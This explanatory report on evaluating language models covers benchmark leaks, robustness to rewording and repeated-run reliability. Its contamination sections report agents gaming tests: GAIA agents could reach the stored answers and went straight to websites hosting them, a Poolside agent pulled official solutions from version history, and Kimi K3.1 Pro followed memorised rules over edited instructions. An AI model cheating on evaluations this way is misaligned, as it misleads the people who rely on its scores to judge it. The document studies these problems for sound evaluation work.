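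Scores on new, unpublished problems are strong evidence that contamination does not explain all of the progress on GSM8K. The best models were scoring over 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024. If they had got there mostly by memorizing answers, their scores would have collapsed on the new problems. Even Phi-2, which dropped by six points, solved over half of them.

The frontier models may still have seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for these models' results: the developers had filtered the training data more carefully, or the models had become good enough at arithmetic that leaks did not matter. They leaned towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral seemed unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

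Leaked questions didn't fully explain the drops either. The team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Models that assigned it a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). The Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K.

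### The nearest test on 2026 models

GSM1k covers school arithmetic and models from 2024 or earlier. The closest equivalent for recent models is MaxxBench, a set of modified coding tasks by Lo and Lo. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran these tasks. The original tasks come from DeepSWE, whose makers wrote them from scratch and, according to Epoch AI, never added the solutions to the public projects involved. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the solutions and tests to match.

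DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any in the GSM1k study, but some of the decline could be because the changes made the tasks harder. Zhang and colleagues showed that people found their two tests about equally hard, and there was no similar check here. Both models kept about four-fifths of their original scores, so most of their ability carried over. Neither model comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so we can't tell from these results whether those companies' models still do as well on fresh tests as they did in 2024.

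The evidence of a leak is more specific for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The team looked for agents that mentioned requirements found only in the hidden tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did it on one. An automatic judge made these counts, and some matches may be good guesses. In one task, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked for a Bach-style chorale, but many music textbooks also list ranges for each voice.

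In an earlier report, Schaeffer and Räuker edited tasks so that the instructions contradicted a hidden rule from the original version, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following that rule. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for this result. An agent that ignores its instructions because it has memorized a different version of the task would be a serious problem at work too.

### Comparing gains across related benchmarks

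If a leak affects only one of two similar benchmarks, models should improve suspiciously fast on that one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used this idea to look for leaks from AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition held that February. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, with the formula

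logit(AIME) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γ · (1 if the model came out after AIME 2025, otherwise 0).

The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. If newer models had memorized the AIME answers, their AIME scores would be higher than their MATH-500 scores predicted, and γ would be positive. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (*p*-value of 0.15). The researchers found no clear sign of inflation but couldn't rule out a modest amount.

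This check needs no access to the models' training data, but it has a serious limitation. If a developer trained heavily on competition problems of every kind, both scores would rise together and γ would stay near zero. The check could also give a false positive if newer models had become especially good at hard problems, because AIME is harder than MATH-500.

### SWE-bench Verified: leaked fixes and faulty tests

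SWE-bench Verified shows how leaks and bad grading can reinforce each other. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and hidden tests check its solution, as in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to remove the unfair ones.

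By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) covers 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138.

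In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test used a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to these problems, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, three points above the best result.

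A model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test because it can reproduce the function name the test expects. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One needed a new option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the project had added this option around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise, so memorization could explain the rise, though this doesn't show that it did.

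To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. Because GPT-5 could see the original fix, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of it. All three models could reproduce details of some fixes. GPT-5.2 wrote one exact fix after seeing a short piece of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a problem and its fix from the problem's ID number alone.

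These examples leave little doubt that all three models had trained on some of the material. The evidence about how much this training raised their scores is weaker. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it published only examples, without a count of how many of the 500 problems each model could recite. Those problems may also have been easier for other reasons. Even so, a rise of a few points on this benchmark is no longer good evidence of better programming.

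OpenAI ran the same kind of check on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder leaks, with no model reproducing a complete fix. But its later audit showed that the benchmark was a poor test for other reasons.

### GAIA: answers within the agent's reach

GAIA tests whether agents can research questions and combine what they find. It has 450 questions with definite answers, and a Princeton team runs agents on the 165 public ones, according to the university's *GAIA Benchmark* page. Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues used these runs to study how reliable agents are. They then checked their own harness and found three ways an agent could get the answers, which they describe in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

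For each task, the harness stored the question and the correct answer together in a file called `input.json`. The harness gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder that held the file. The team has since removed the answers from the file.

Many tasks also come with attachments, and their folder paths contained "gaia-benchmark". The agent could tell from this which test it was taking and therefore what to search for, though the name didn't reveal any answers. The team removed it.

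The third leak was on the web. The agents had internet access because many GAIA tasks require browsing, and the team found many cases where an agent went straight to a site with a copy of GAIA's answers. The team has blocked the common sites that host them.

Princeton saw agents copy answers from the websites, but it reports only that the answer file gave them an opportunity to cheat. To work out how much the leak raised the scores, a reader would need to know how often agents copied answers and how many of those agents would have failed otherwise.

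The audit also found faults that made the agents look worse. The agents failed every task with an Excel file because the harness lacked a piece of software, and they had no way to write files. Princeton fixed these faults along with the leaks, so a change in an agent's score between the old harness and the new one wouldn't measure the effect of the leaks alone.

Other agent benchmarks have had similar problems. Scale Labs found that search agents came across the answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. By the earlier formula, this would add only 1.2 points to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60%, but that could still change the order of two nearly tied models.

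### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions private prevents most leaks, but it also stops outsiders from checking the answer key. The errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems show how long mistakes can go unnoticed when few people see the questions. Testers also have to send private questions to the company whose model they are testing, unless they can run the model on their own computers. Because of this risk, Zhang and colleagues kept back a few GSM1k problems. They promised to release the full set by June 2025, or earlier if enough open models reached 95%. Such a promise seems a good compromise, since it lets outsiders check the results eventually.

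Comparing public and private scores can reveal a leak only if the two sets of tasks also match. On Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* page, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on a private set of companies' code, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The two models switched order, which matters to a buyer. But the private tasks come from different software, so the drops may have nothing to do with memorized answers.

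Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes LiveBench, which adds problems from recent competitions every month. The questions can stay public because new ones soon replace them. However, scores from different months are hard to compare, since 75% in March and 80% in September may reflect easier questions. Testers can rerun the older model on the new questions, but only while its developer still offers it. This approach suits the association well because tenants send about 100 new messages a week. The association can score both models on messages that arrived after the newer model's release, using each tenant's record as it stood when the message came in.

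Generating variants of existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. A program can change the numbers in a maths problem for each test, so that memorizing an old answer doesn't help. But a model may have learned the steps for that one type of problem, and changing the numbers won't reveal this. Larger changes, like those in MaxxBench, test more but require new solutions and new checks on difficulty.

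Designers of agent tests can cut off internet access, as DeepSWE does, or block particular sites. Neither is enough if the answers are already on the computer. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes an agent that found the official solutions in a project's version history. It also describes other exploits that remained after the company removed that history. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that finding solutions online is the most common way agents exploit its tasks, so the team plans to have an AI judge read the record of every successful run and to let submitters challenge the verdict.

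Checking an agent's records for leaked answers, rather than blocking websites, lets the agent keep using the web, which matters when the job involves research. An agent that does well with many sites blocked may behave differently when a buyer gives it full access. Looking up a published answer would be cheating on GAIA, but most employers would want an agent to do it.

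## Changing the wording and the conditions

Even an unleaked test set usually contains only one wording of each question. The association's 200 messages contain one tenant's wording for each fault, but next winter other tenants will report the same faults with different words and typing errors. A robustness test estimates how much of the model's 90% score would remain with these changes in wording and spelling.

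### How to run a robustness test

The association would start by choosing which changes to make to the messages, such as adding typing errors, capitals or a long apology before the complaint. The most useful changes are ones that tenants really make, and the best place to find them is the archive of old messages.

The next step is to check that the right mark has stayed the same, because automatic editing can easily alter it. For example, one common edit deletes short, frequent words. If these include "not", "the boiler is not leaking" becomes "the boiler is leaking". The two repair managers should mark the changed messages without seeing the originals, and drop any message whose right mark has changed.

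The model then marks the original and reworded messages with the same prompt and settings. It should also mark the originals a second time, since some marks will differ between runs by chance. If six marks change in the second run of the originals and 20 change in the run with reworded messages, the rewording probably caused about 14 of those 20 changes. Without the second run, it would seem to have caused all 20.

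Finally, the association reports the drop in accuracy and its margin of error. Suppose 14 of the 20 changed marks went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, and Miller's paired formula gives a margin of about 4.3 points, so chance could explain the whole drop. Testing several reworded copies of each message would narrow the margin, as long as the calculation treats the copies of one message as a cluster.

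### Two measures that can disagree

One common measure compares average accuracy before and after the change:

robustness ratio = accuracy on changed questions / accuracy on original questions.

Another is agreement, the share of questions that the model answers identically under every version, whether or not the answer is right.

Suppose models C and D each get 180 of the 200 original messages right. When the messages are reworded, C gets 12 of its 180 wrong but gets 12 right that it had missed before. D gets 20 of its 180 wrong and still misses the other 20.

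| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ratio | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 88% |
| D | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 90% |

C is more robust by the ratio and D by agreement. The ratio is the better guide to how many tenants will get a wrong mark, while agreement is the better guide to whether two tenants with the same leak will be treated the same.

C's ratio doesn't reflect 24 changed marks because the gains cancel the losses, and a model that labels every message urgent has perfect agreement however many it gets wrong. HELM's rule avoids both problems by giving credit only for messages that the model gets right in every version. By that rule, C scores 84% and D scores 80%.

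The ratio can also make a weak model look robust on multiple-choice questions. A model that falls from 30% to 25% on questions with four options has a ratio of 0.83, even though it is now doing no better than guessing. Agreement tends to fall as testers add versions, so 90% agreement over 24 versions is a much stronger result than 90% over two.

### Early findings on format and irrelevant details

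Well before the current models came out, Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that changing only the capital letters, spaces or separators in a prompt could greatly affect a model's performance.

Fodor's review *Line Goes Up?* (2025) collects other early results. In one study, reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. Replacing the option letters with unusual characters lowered accuracy by about five points on average. In a study of ChatGPT, slightly rewording the questions changed between 20% and 40% of its answers. Fodor concludes that benchmark scores are not a reliable indicator of general ability.

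The ChatGPT figure probably overstates the effect of wording. Fodor also cites evidence that ChatGPT switched answers much more often than people did when asked the same question again, so some of its answers would have changed even without a change in wording.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, studied the limits of mathematical reasoning by turning GSM8K's school maths problems into templates that a program can fill with new names and numbers. Changing the numbers changes the right answer but not the method of solving the problem. In a related test called GSM-NoOp, each problem also gains a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, a plumber fits 12 valves on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, three of which are brass. How many valves did the plumber fit? A model that subtracts the brass ones answers 24 instead of 27.

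A drop on such problems doesn't necessarily mean a model can't reason. The new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, and the extra clause makes the problem longer. A person might also assume that a detail in a maths problem is there for a reason.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses control problems to separate some of these explanations. For each misleading clause, the researchers wrote a harmless one of about the same length that used the same number in a way unrelated to the calculation. If accuracy falls with the misleading clause but not with the harmless one, the cause must be the clause's meaning, because both clauses contain the same number and are about the same length.

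Another control added harmless text to the ordinary template problems. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the original when the models answered directly and within 1.6 points when they reasoned step by step, so extra length alone seems to matter very little. These controls don't show whether a clause that misleads models would also mislead people. Researchers would have to give the problems to people to find out, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k.

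### Typos, spaces and quotation marks in Brittlebench

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and the graduate science test GPQA, and then repeated the tests with edited questions. The edits included misspelled, split or deleted words, stray characters around the question, a persona for the model, and rewordings by GPT-4o.

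The table shows the average accuracy of five of the models when the prompt contained no solved examples. "Rearranged" means that GPT-4o changed the sentence structure.

| Model | Unchanged | Typos | Random spaces | Quotation marks | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 72.2% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 64.7% | 69.5% | 73.2% | 68.3% |
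| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 59.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 34.1% | 21.9% | 45.3% |

The paper's headline result, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1-8B, the weakest model in the table. Adding five quotation marks before and after each question halved its accuracy, to slightly below what random guessing would score on four-option questions. Even a model that could not process the questions would get some right by guessing, so Llama may often have failed to give its answer in the format the scoring software required. That would be a real failure for the association, whose software also has to read the model's marks, but it would be easy to notice and probably easy to fix.

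The test text had many more typos than most people make. By default, the program gave each word a 50% chance of an error, so "There has been no heating since Sunday" might become "Thre has been no heatign since Sudnay". When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy generally fell as typos increased, so ordinary typing should reduce these models' accuracy less than the table suggests. Even with the heavy typos, Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score fell by only about 2%.

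GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, but lowered Claude's by only 0.2. Nearly every other edit also lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, though stray characters around the question had almost no effect. A similar loss from so many unrelated edits might come from some other difference between the runs, and the team ran each version only once. GPT-5 was also using minimal reasoning, so the results don't show how it would do with more.

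The team used GPT-5 to check whether the riskiest edits changed the meaning of the questions. Of 2,400 edited questions, GPT-5 marked only five as having lost crucial information. In one kind of failure, splitting up a phrase such as "greater than" changed the logic of the question.

More of the edited questions may be faulty than GPT-5 found. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, most of the disagreements were probably over questions that it accepted and the experts rejected. If so, around 5% of the edited questions might be faulty, which could explain a meaningful part of a four-point drop.

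Some edits were clearly unsuitable for the test they changed. On HumanEval's programming tasks, edits to individual words cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the damaged words into their code. For example, they wrote `numbe r` instead of `number`, and a split that is only a nuisance in a sentence stops a program from running.

Among the six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, a single edit also changed the order in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it doesn't mean most comparisons are worthless. But the choice of edit can matter a lot to a buyer. Qwen3-32B leads Claude Opus 4.5 by about three points on the unchanged questions. Typos put Claude slightly ahead, while random spaces widen Qwen's lead to eight points.

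Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.5, three kinds of edit lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it, excluding questions where the software couldn't extract an answer. The edits also made the reasoning worse, according to a GPT-5 judge, which may be why it helped so little.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

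Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score. They record a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one, then divide the variance of these results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that occurs within questions, across different versions of the same question. This within-question variance is large when the same question gets right answers in some versions and wrong answers in others. The rest is variance between questions, which is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard.

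A model that gets the same 80% of questions right in every version has a brittleness of zero, while one that gets each question right in 80% of its versions has a brittleness of 100%.

Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because each version was run only once, so any random change in an answer counts as an effect of wording. They also depend on the team's choice of edits, and harsher edits would raise them.

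Wording can account for a high share of a model's variance even when few of its answers are wrong. If a model makes only five mistakes in a thousand answers and all five come from unusual wording, wording accounts for nearly all of the variance. The association would need to know the number of failures as well as the share.

### Does robustness come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested their claim that robustness comes with mastery of a task by giving nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA.

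Each question appeared in 24 versions, which combined

- two wordings of the prompt
- two or four solved examples
- no noise, altered spaces, or random characters at both ends
- two temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on a dataset with its agreement across all 24 versions. Higher accuracy usually came with higher agreement, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in agreement across the 54 combinations of model and dataset.

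Some of this connection is unavoidable, because agreement across versions must approach 100% as accuracy does. If a model is right 99.9% of the time on average across 24 versions, it can get at most 2.4% of the questions wrong in one or more versions, so it must answer at least 97.6% correctly in all 24.

To see whether the models did better than chance, the researchers calculated how often a model with accuracy *p* and independent mistakes would be right in all 24 versions. This baseline is *p*²⁴, which is about 48% at 97% accuracy and about 0.5% at 80%.

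The models easily beat this baseline. On IMDB they were 95% to 97% accurate. Their exact scores give baselines between 33% and 54%, but their actual agreement was between 81% and 94%.

But the baseline is easy to beat, because real mistakes aren't independent and tend to fall on the hardest questions. A model that always misses the same 20 of the association's 200 messages has 100% agreement, while the baseline for its 90% accuracy is 8%. Beating the baseline shows that mistakes cluster on certain questions, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect. Running one unchanged version 24 times would be a better comparison, because it would show how much agreement the model can reach without any change in wording.

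The IMDB results also show that a model can be 95% to 97% accurate and still give some people a different answer because of how they wrote. Even on this easy task, the answers changed on 6% to 19% of the reviews. The different temperatures may have caused some of these changes, so the effect of wording and format alone was probably smaller. These percentages are also not error rates, because they compare answers across versions of the same review, while a tenant sends only one version of a message.

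The strongest evidence against relying on accuracy comes from two of OpenAI's open-weight models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate. Across 24 versions of each question, the larger model always gave the same answer for 78% of the questions, compared with only 56% for the smaller one. With 100 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. A buyer comparing the models by accuracy would consider them equal and could easily pick the less robust one.

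This is consistent with the 92.4% because most of the variance is between datasets. Film reviews are easy and GPQA is hard for all nine models, so a line through all the results fits well even though two models with the same accuracy can differ in robustness. The result is more useful for predicting which tasks will be stable than for choosing between two models on one task.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed results from ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, and again found that models were generally more robust on easier datasets. One exception in ToRR's own results was Llama 3.1 8B on FinQA, a set of financial questions. It had the highest robustness score of 14 models, at 63%, but its accuracy was only 4%. ToRR's robustness score measures how much a model's scores vary, and they can't vary much if the model nearly always fails.

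All nine models in the new experiments were open-weight. ToRR covers some closed models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but they date from 2024. The claim still needs testing on current closed models, which many businesses would buy.

### Where the two studies conflict

The two studies found different effects of stray characters on average accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that altered spaces and random text at both ends of the prompt made very little difference, while Romanou and colleagues found that a few quotation marks lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by between about 5 and 22 points.

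The solved examples in every version of the Ashury-Tahan study might have helped by showing the models how to format their answers. But in Brittlebench, Qwen3-8B lost 27 points because of quotation marks even with examples in the prompt. The choice of models probably matters more, since the largest losses in Brittlebench were in models with 8 billion parameters, and most of the models in the Ashury-Tahan study were much larger.

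The studies agree more on rewording. Paraphrases by a language model lowered the scores of most Brittlebench models by less than a point, with GPT-5 the main exception. However, Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases might make questions easier by standardizing the language. A tenant's own rewording is likely to be messier. The 24 versions also included no typos, which were among the most damaging edits in Brittlebench.

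Their practical conclusions differ more than their data do. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, because robustness will improve along with performance. They also say models are already reliable enough to use on older, easier tasks. That seems reasonable for a task where a model is right 99% of the time and a mistake does little harm.

This is much less reassuring for the association, whose new model is 90% accurate. gpt-oss-20b was 94% accurate on BoolQ but still changed its answer on 44% of the questions. Even if the new model's average accuracy were the same in every version, a tenant would be in danger if a stray character made it label their gas leak "can wait".

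### Changes that should change the answer

A good model's answers have to change when an edit matters and stay the same otherwise. A model that gave the same answer after every edit would have perfect agreement, but its answer would also stay the same if "not" were added to "the boiler is leaking".

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested changes to both wording and conditions on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. They trained a small model to write seven kinds of variant and another to reject faulty ones. Some variants reword the question and keep the answer. Others ask for the cause of an event, add a detail that makes a different option correct, or change "will" to "will not" so that the least plausible option becomes correct.

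GPT-4o scored 74.2% on the original questions and averaged 65.7% on the variants. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the best of the open-weight models, fell much further, from 71.8% to 37.6%. Negation accounted for the largest share of the losses and restating the question for the smallest.

In *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 9% when the question asked what would not happen. Guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%, so its errors must have been systematic. Most likely, it missed the "not" and kept picking the plausible continuation.

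The variants seem to have more faults than the Brittlebench edits. When Li and colleagues checked 350 SAGE variants by hand, only 86.6% met all the requirements. The other 13.4% could in principle account for all of GPT-4o's loss of about 8.5 points on HellaSwag, but not for Qwen's loss of 34 points. Some of the rejected variants may still have had the right answer key, since the check also rejected variants of the wrong type.

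The team also applied the method to MMLU, where some variants alter the answer options. In one question, three people want to start a business and sell shares to the public, and the right answer is a corporation. A variant adds a fifth option, "none of the above", and a law against new businesses selling shares, which makes the new option correct. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original questions to 67.3% on the variants.

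Given these results, a buyer can't assume that a model that answers a question correctly in every paraphrase will still be right when a detail changes the answer. GPT-4o was the only closed model in the study and dates from 2024, so the size of its losses isn't a good guide to current frontier models. The association should include in its test pairs of similar messages with different correct marks, such as "the gas is off" and "the gas smells off".

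### Adding a conversation around the question

Tenants may chat before asking their question, add irrelevant details or question the model's reply. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned single questions into short conversations to see whether this changed the answers of nine models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral.

In some conversations, a simulated user gave clues to their first language, level of education, insurance status or way of speaking before asking the question. In others, the researchers tried to lead the model into error by suggesting a wrong answer, including a false statement, supplying loosely related information or asking "Are you sure?" after it replied.

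The questions came from two mathematics tests (GSM8K and AIME), the medical benchmark HealthBench, and StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The main measure was the degradation rate:

degradation rate = questions right before but wrong after / questions right before.

The degradation rate leaves out gains, so it can be high even when average accuracy barely changes. A separate flip rate counts changes in both directions, as a share of all questions.

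Bait led to degradation rates above 15% in every model family. On HealthBench, loosely related information led to the highest degradation rate, 27.2%. The simulated users led to rates above 17% on HealthBench and up to 12.5% on StrongReject.

Kondrup and colleagues don't report how often answers changed when a question was repeated with nothing added, so it is hard to know how much of the degradation the conversations caused. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on any run. If testers select the questions it got right and ask them again, it will get 10% of those wrong, which is a degradation rate of 10% without any conversation. The researchers averaged five runs at a temperature of 0.7, which makes such a baseline more precise but doesn't remove it.

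The samples were also small, with only 15 problems from AIME and 100 questions each from HealthBench and StrongReject. The edits preserved the task in all of the HealthBench questions but only 35% of the StrongReject questions, according to an automatic check. The researchers think the checking model may have refused to judge some of the harmful requests, but the StrongReject results still deserve less weight than the others.

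The best answer to a medical question can depend on who is asking. Someone without insurance may need advice about cheaper treatment, and someone still learning English may need simpler wording. HealthBench's grading criteria were written for the original question, so an answer that suits the simulated user better may score lower. Tests with simulated users also can't show how well real patients do with a chatbot's help.

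Asking "Are you sure?" is a cleaner test because it adds no information about the problem. If the association's model marks a dripping tap "can wait" but changes that to "urgent" whenever the tenant challenges it, tenants who push back will get plumbers sooner than tenants with worse leaks who don't. To measure this, the association could ask the question after both right and wrong marks, and count how often the model corrects a mistake and how often it abandons a right answer. It should run each conversation several times with and without the challenge.

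## Running the same task many times

Repeated runs show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones, which can't be determined from an average score. The difference matters most for agents, because an agent may take an action, such as booking a plumber, before anyone reads its answer.

### Two agents that are both right 80% of the time

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 repair jobs five times. One gets the same 80 jobs right every time and the same 20 wrong. The other has an independent 80% chance of getting each job right on each attempt. Both average 80%, but on pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at a job succeed, the first scores 80% and the second about 33% (0.8⁵).

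If *p*ₜ is the chance of success on task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, then

pass^k = (1/*T*) Σₜ *p*ₜᵏ

pass@k = (1/*T*) Σₜ [1 − (1 − *p*ₜ)ᵏ].

With one run, both formulas give the ordinary average. As the number of runs grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks the agent never fails, and pass@k rises towards the share it can solve at all. The steady agent stays at 80% on both. The erratic agent's pass@5 is 99.97%, which is 67 points higher than its pass^5.

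Nobody knows the true *p*ₜ, so testers estimate it from a limited number of runs. If a job succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the best estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For a job with four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, which is slightly too high on average. Five runs can't give an estimate of pass^10 without further assumptions.

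A tenant sends each message once, so about 20 in 100 tenants will get the wrong result with either agent. Staff can learn which jobs the steady agent gets wrong, but the erratic agent's failures have no such pattern. Repetition can help the erratic agent, however. If the job is only to mark a message "urgent" or "can wait", taking the majority of five runs would raise its accuracy from 80% to 94%, while the steady agent's would stay the same. The vote has to happen before the agent acts, because five runs of a booking agent could book five plumbers.

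Pass^k is easy to misread as a success rate. Toloka, which sells AI training and evaluation data, reports in its blog post *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that GPT-5.5 had the best pass^5 of 18 models on routine enterprise tasks, at 52%. Toloka calls this "roughly a coin flip", but an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have a pass^5 of only 3%. Under the most generous scoring, GPT-5.5's score rose to only about 60%. If that scoring counts a task as solved when any of the five runs succeeds, GPT-5.5 was fairly consistent, solving about half the tasks every time, failing about 40% every time, and getting mixed results on the rest.

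### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability has four dimensions, which they found repeatedly in the safety standards of industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
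| | Action types | The runs use a similar mix of actions |
| | Action order | The runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | Costs, time and number of calls vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when field names or date formats change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate |
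| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to 100% for successes and 0% for failures |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent rarely breaks a rule |
| | Harm severity | The rules it breaks do little damage |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. Outcomes, actions and resources count equally toward consistency, while predictability is the Brier score alone.

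The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests used the 165 public GAIA research questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after a check for errors. Each agent did every task five times. GPT-4o also wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers reran the tasks with tool failures and with changed data formats. After finishing, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

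The tool failures were probably milder than they sound. The test software interrupted 20% of tool calls with a timeout, a server error or something similar. But according to the published pseudocode, it retried each interrupted call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the real code works the same way, only about 2% of the agent's calls would still fail after the retries (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and most short tasks would contain no failures.

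### A mistake in the consistency formula

The team released a preprint in February 2026 and a final version later that year for ICML, a machine-learning conference. According to Princeton's tracker, four readers had independently noticed that the preprint's formula for outcome consistency was wrong.

The formula was meant to compare how much a task's results varied with how much they could have varied. If a task succeeds in a share *p* of *K* runs, the observed variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The preprint used a version of the variance designed for estimating a larger population from a sample, which is bigger by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1). It then divided by *p*(1 − *p*) and subtracted the result from 1. For four successes in five runs, this gives

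1 − (0.16 × 5/4)/0.16 = −0.25,

which the software raised to 0. Every task with mixed results had the same problem, whether it succeeded once in five runs or four times.

Switching to the observed variance wouldn't have been enough, because dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by itself always gives 1, and mixed tasks would still score 0. The final version also changes the divisor to 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail task can have. The formula then simplifies to

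outcome consistency = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)².

Four successes in five now score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

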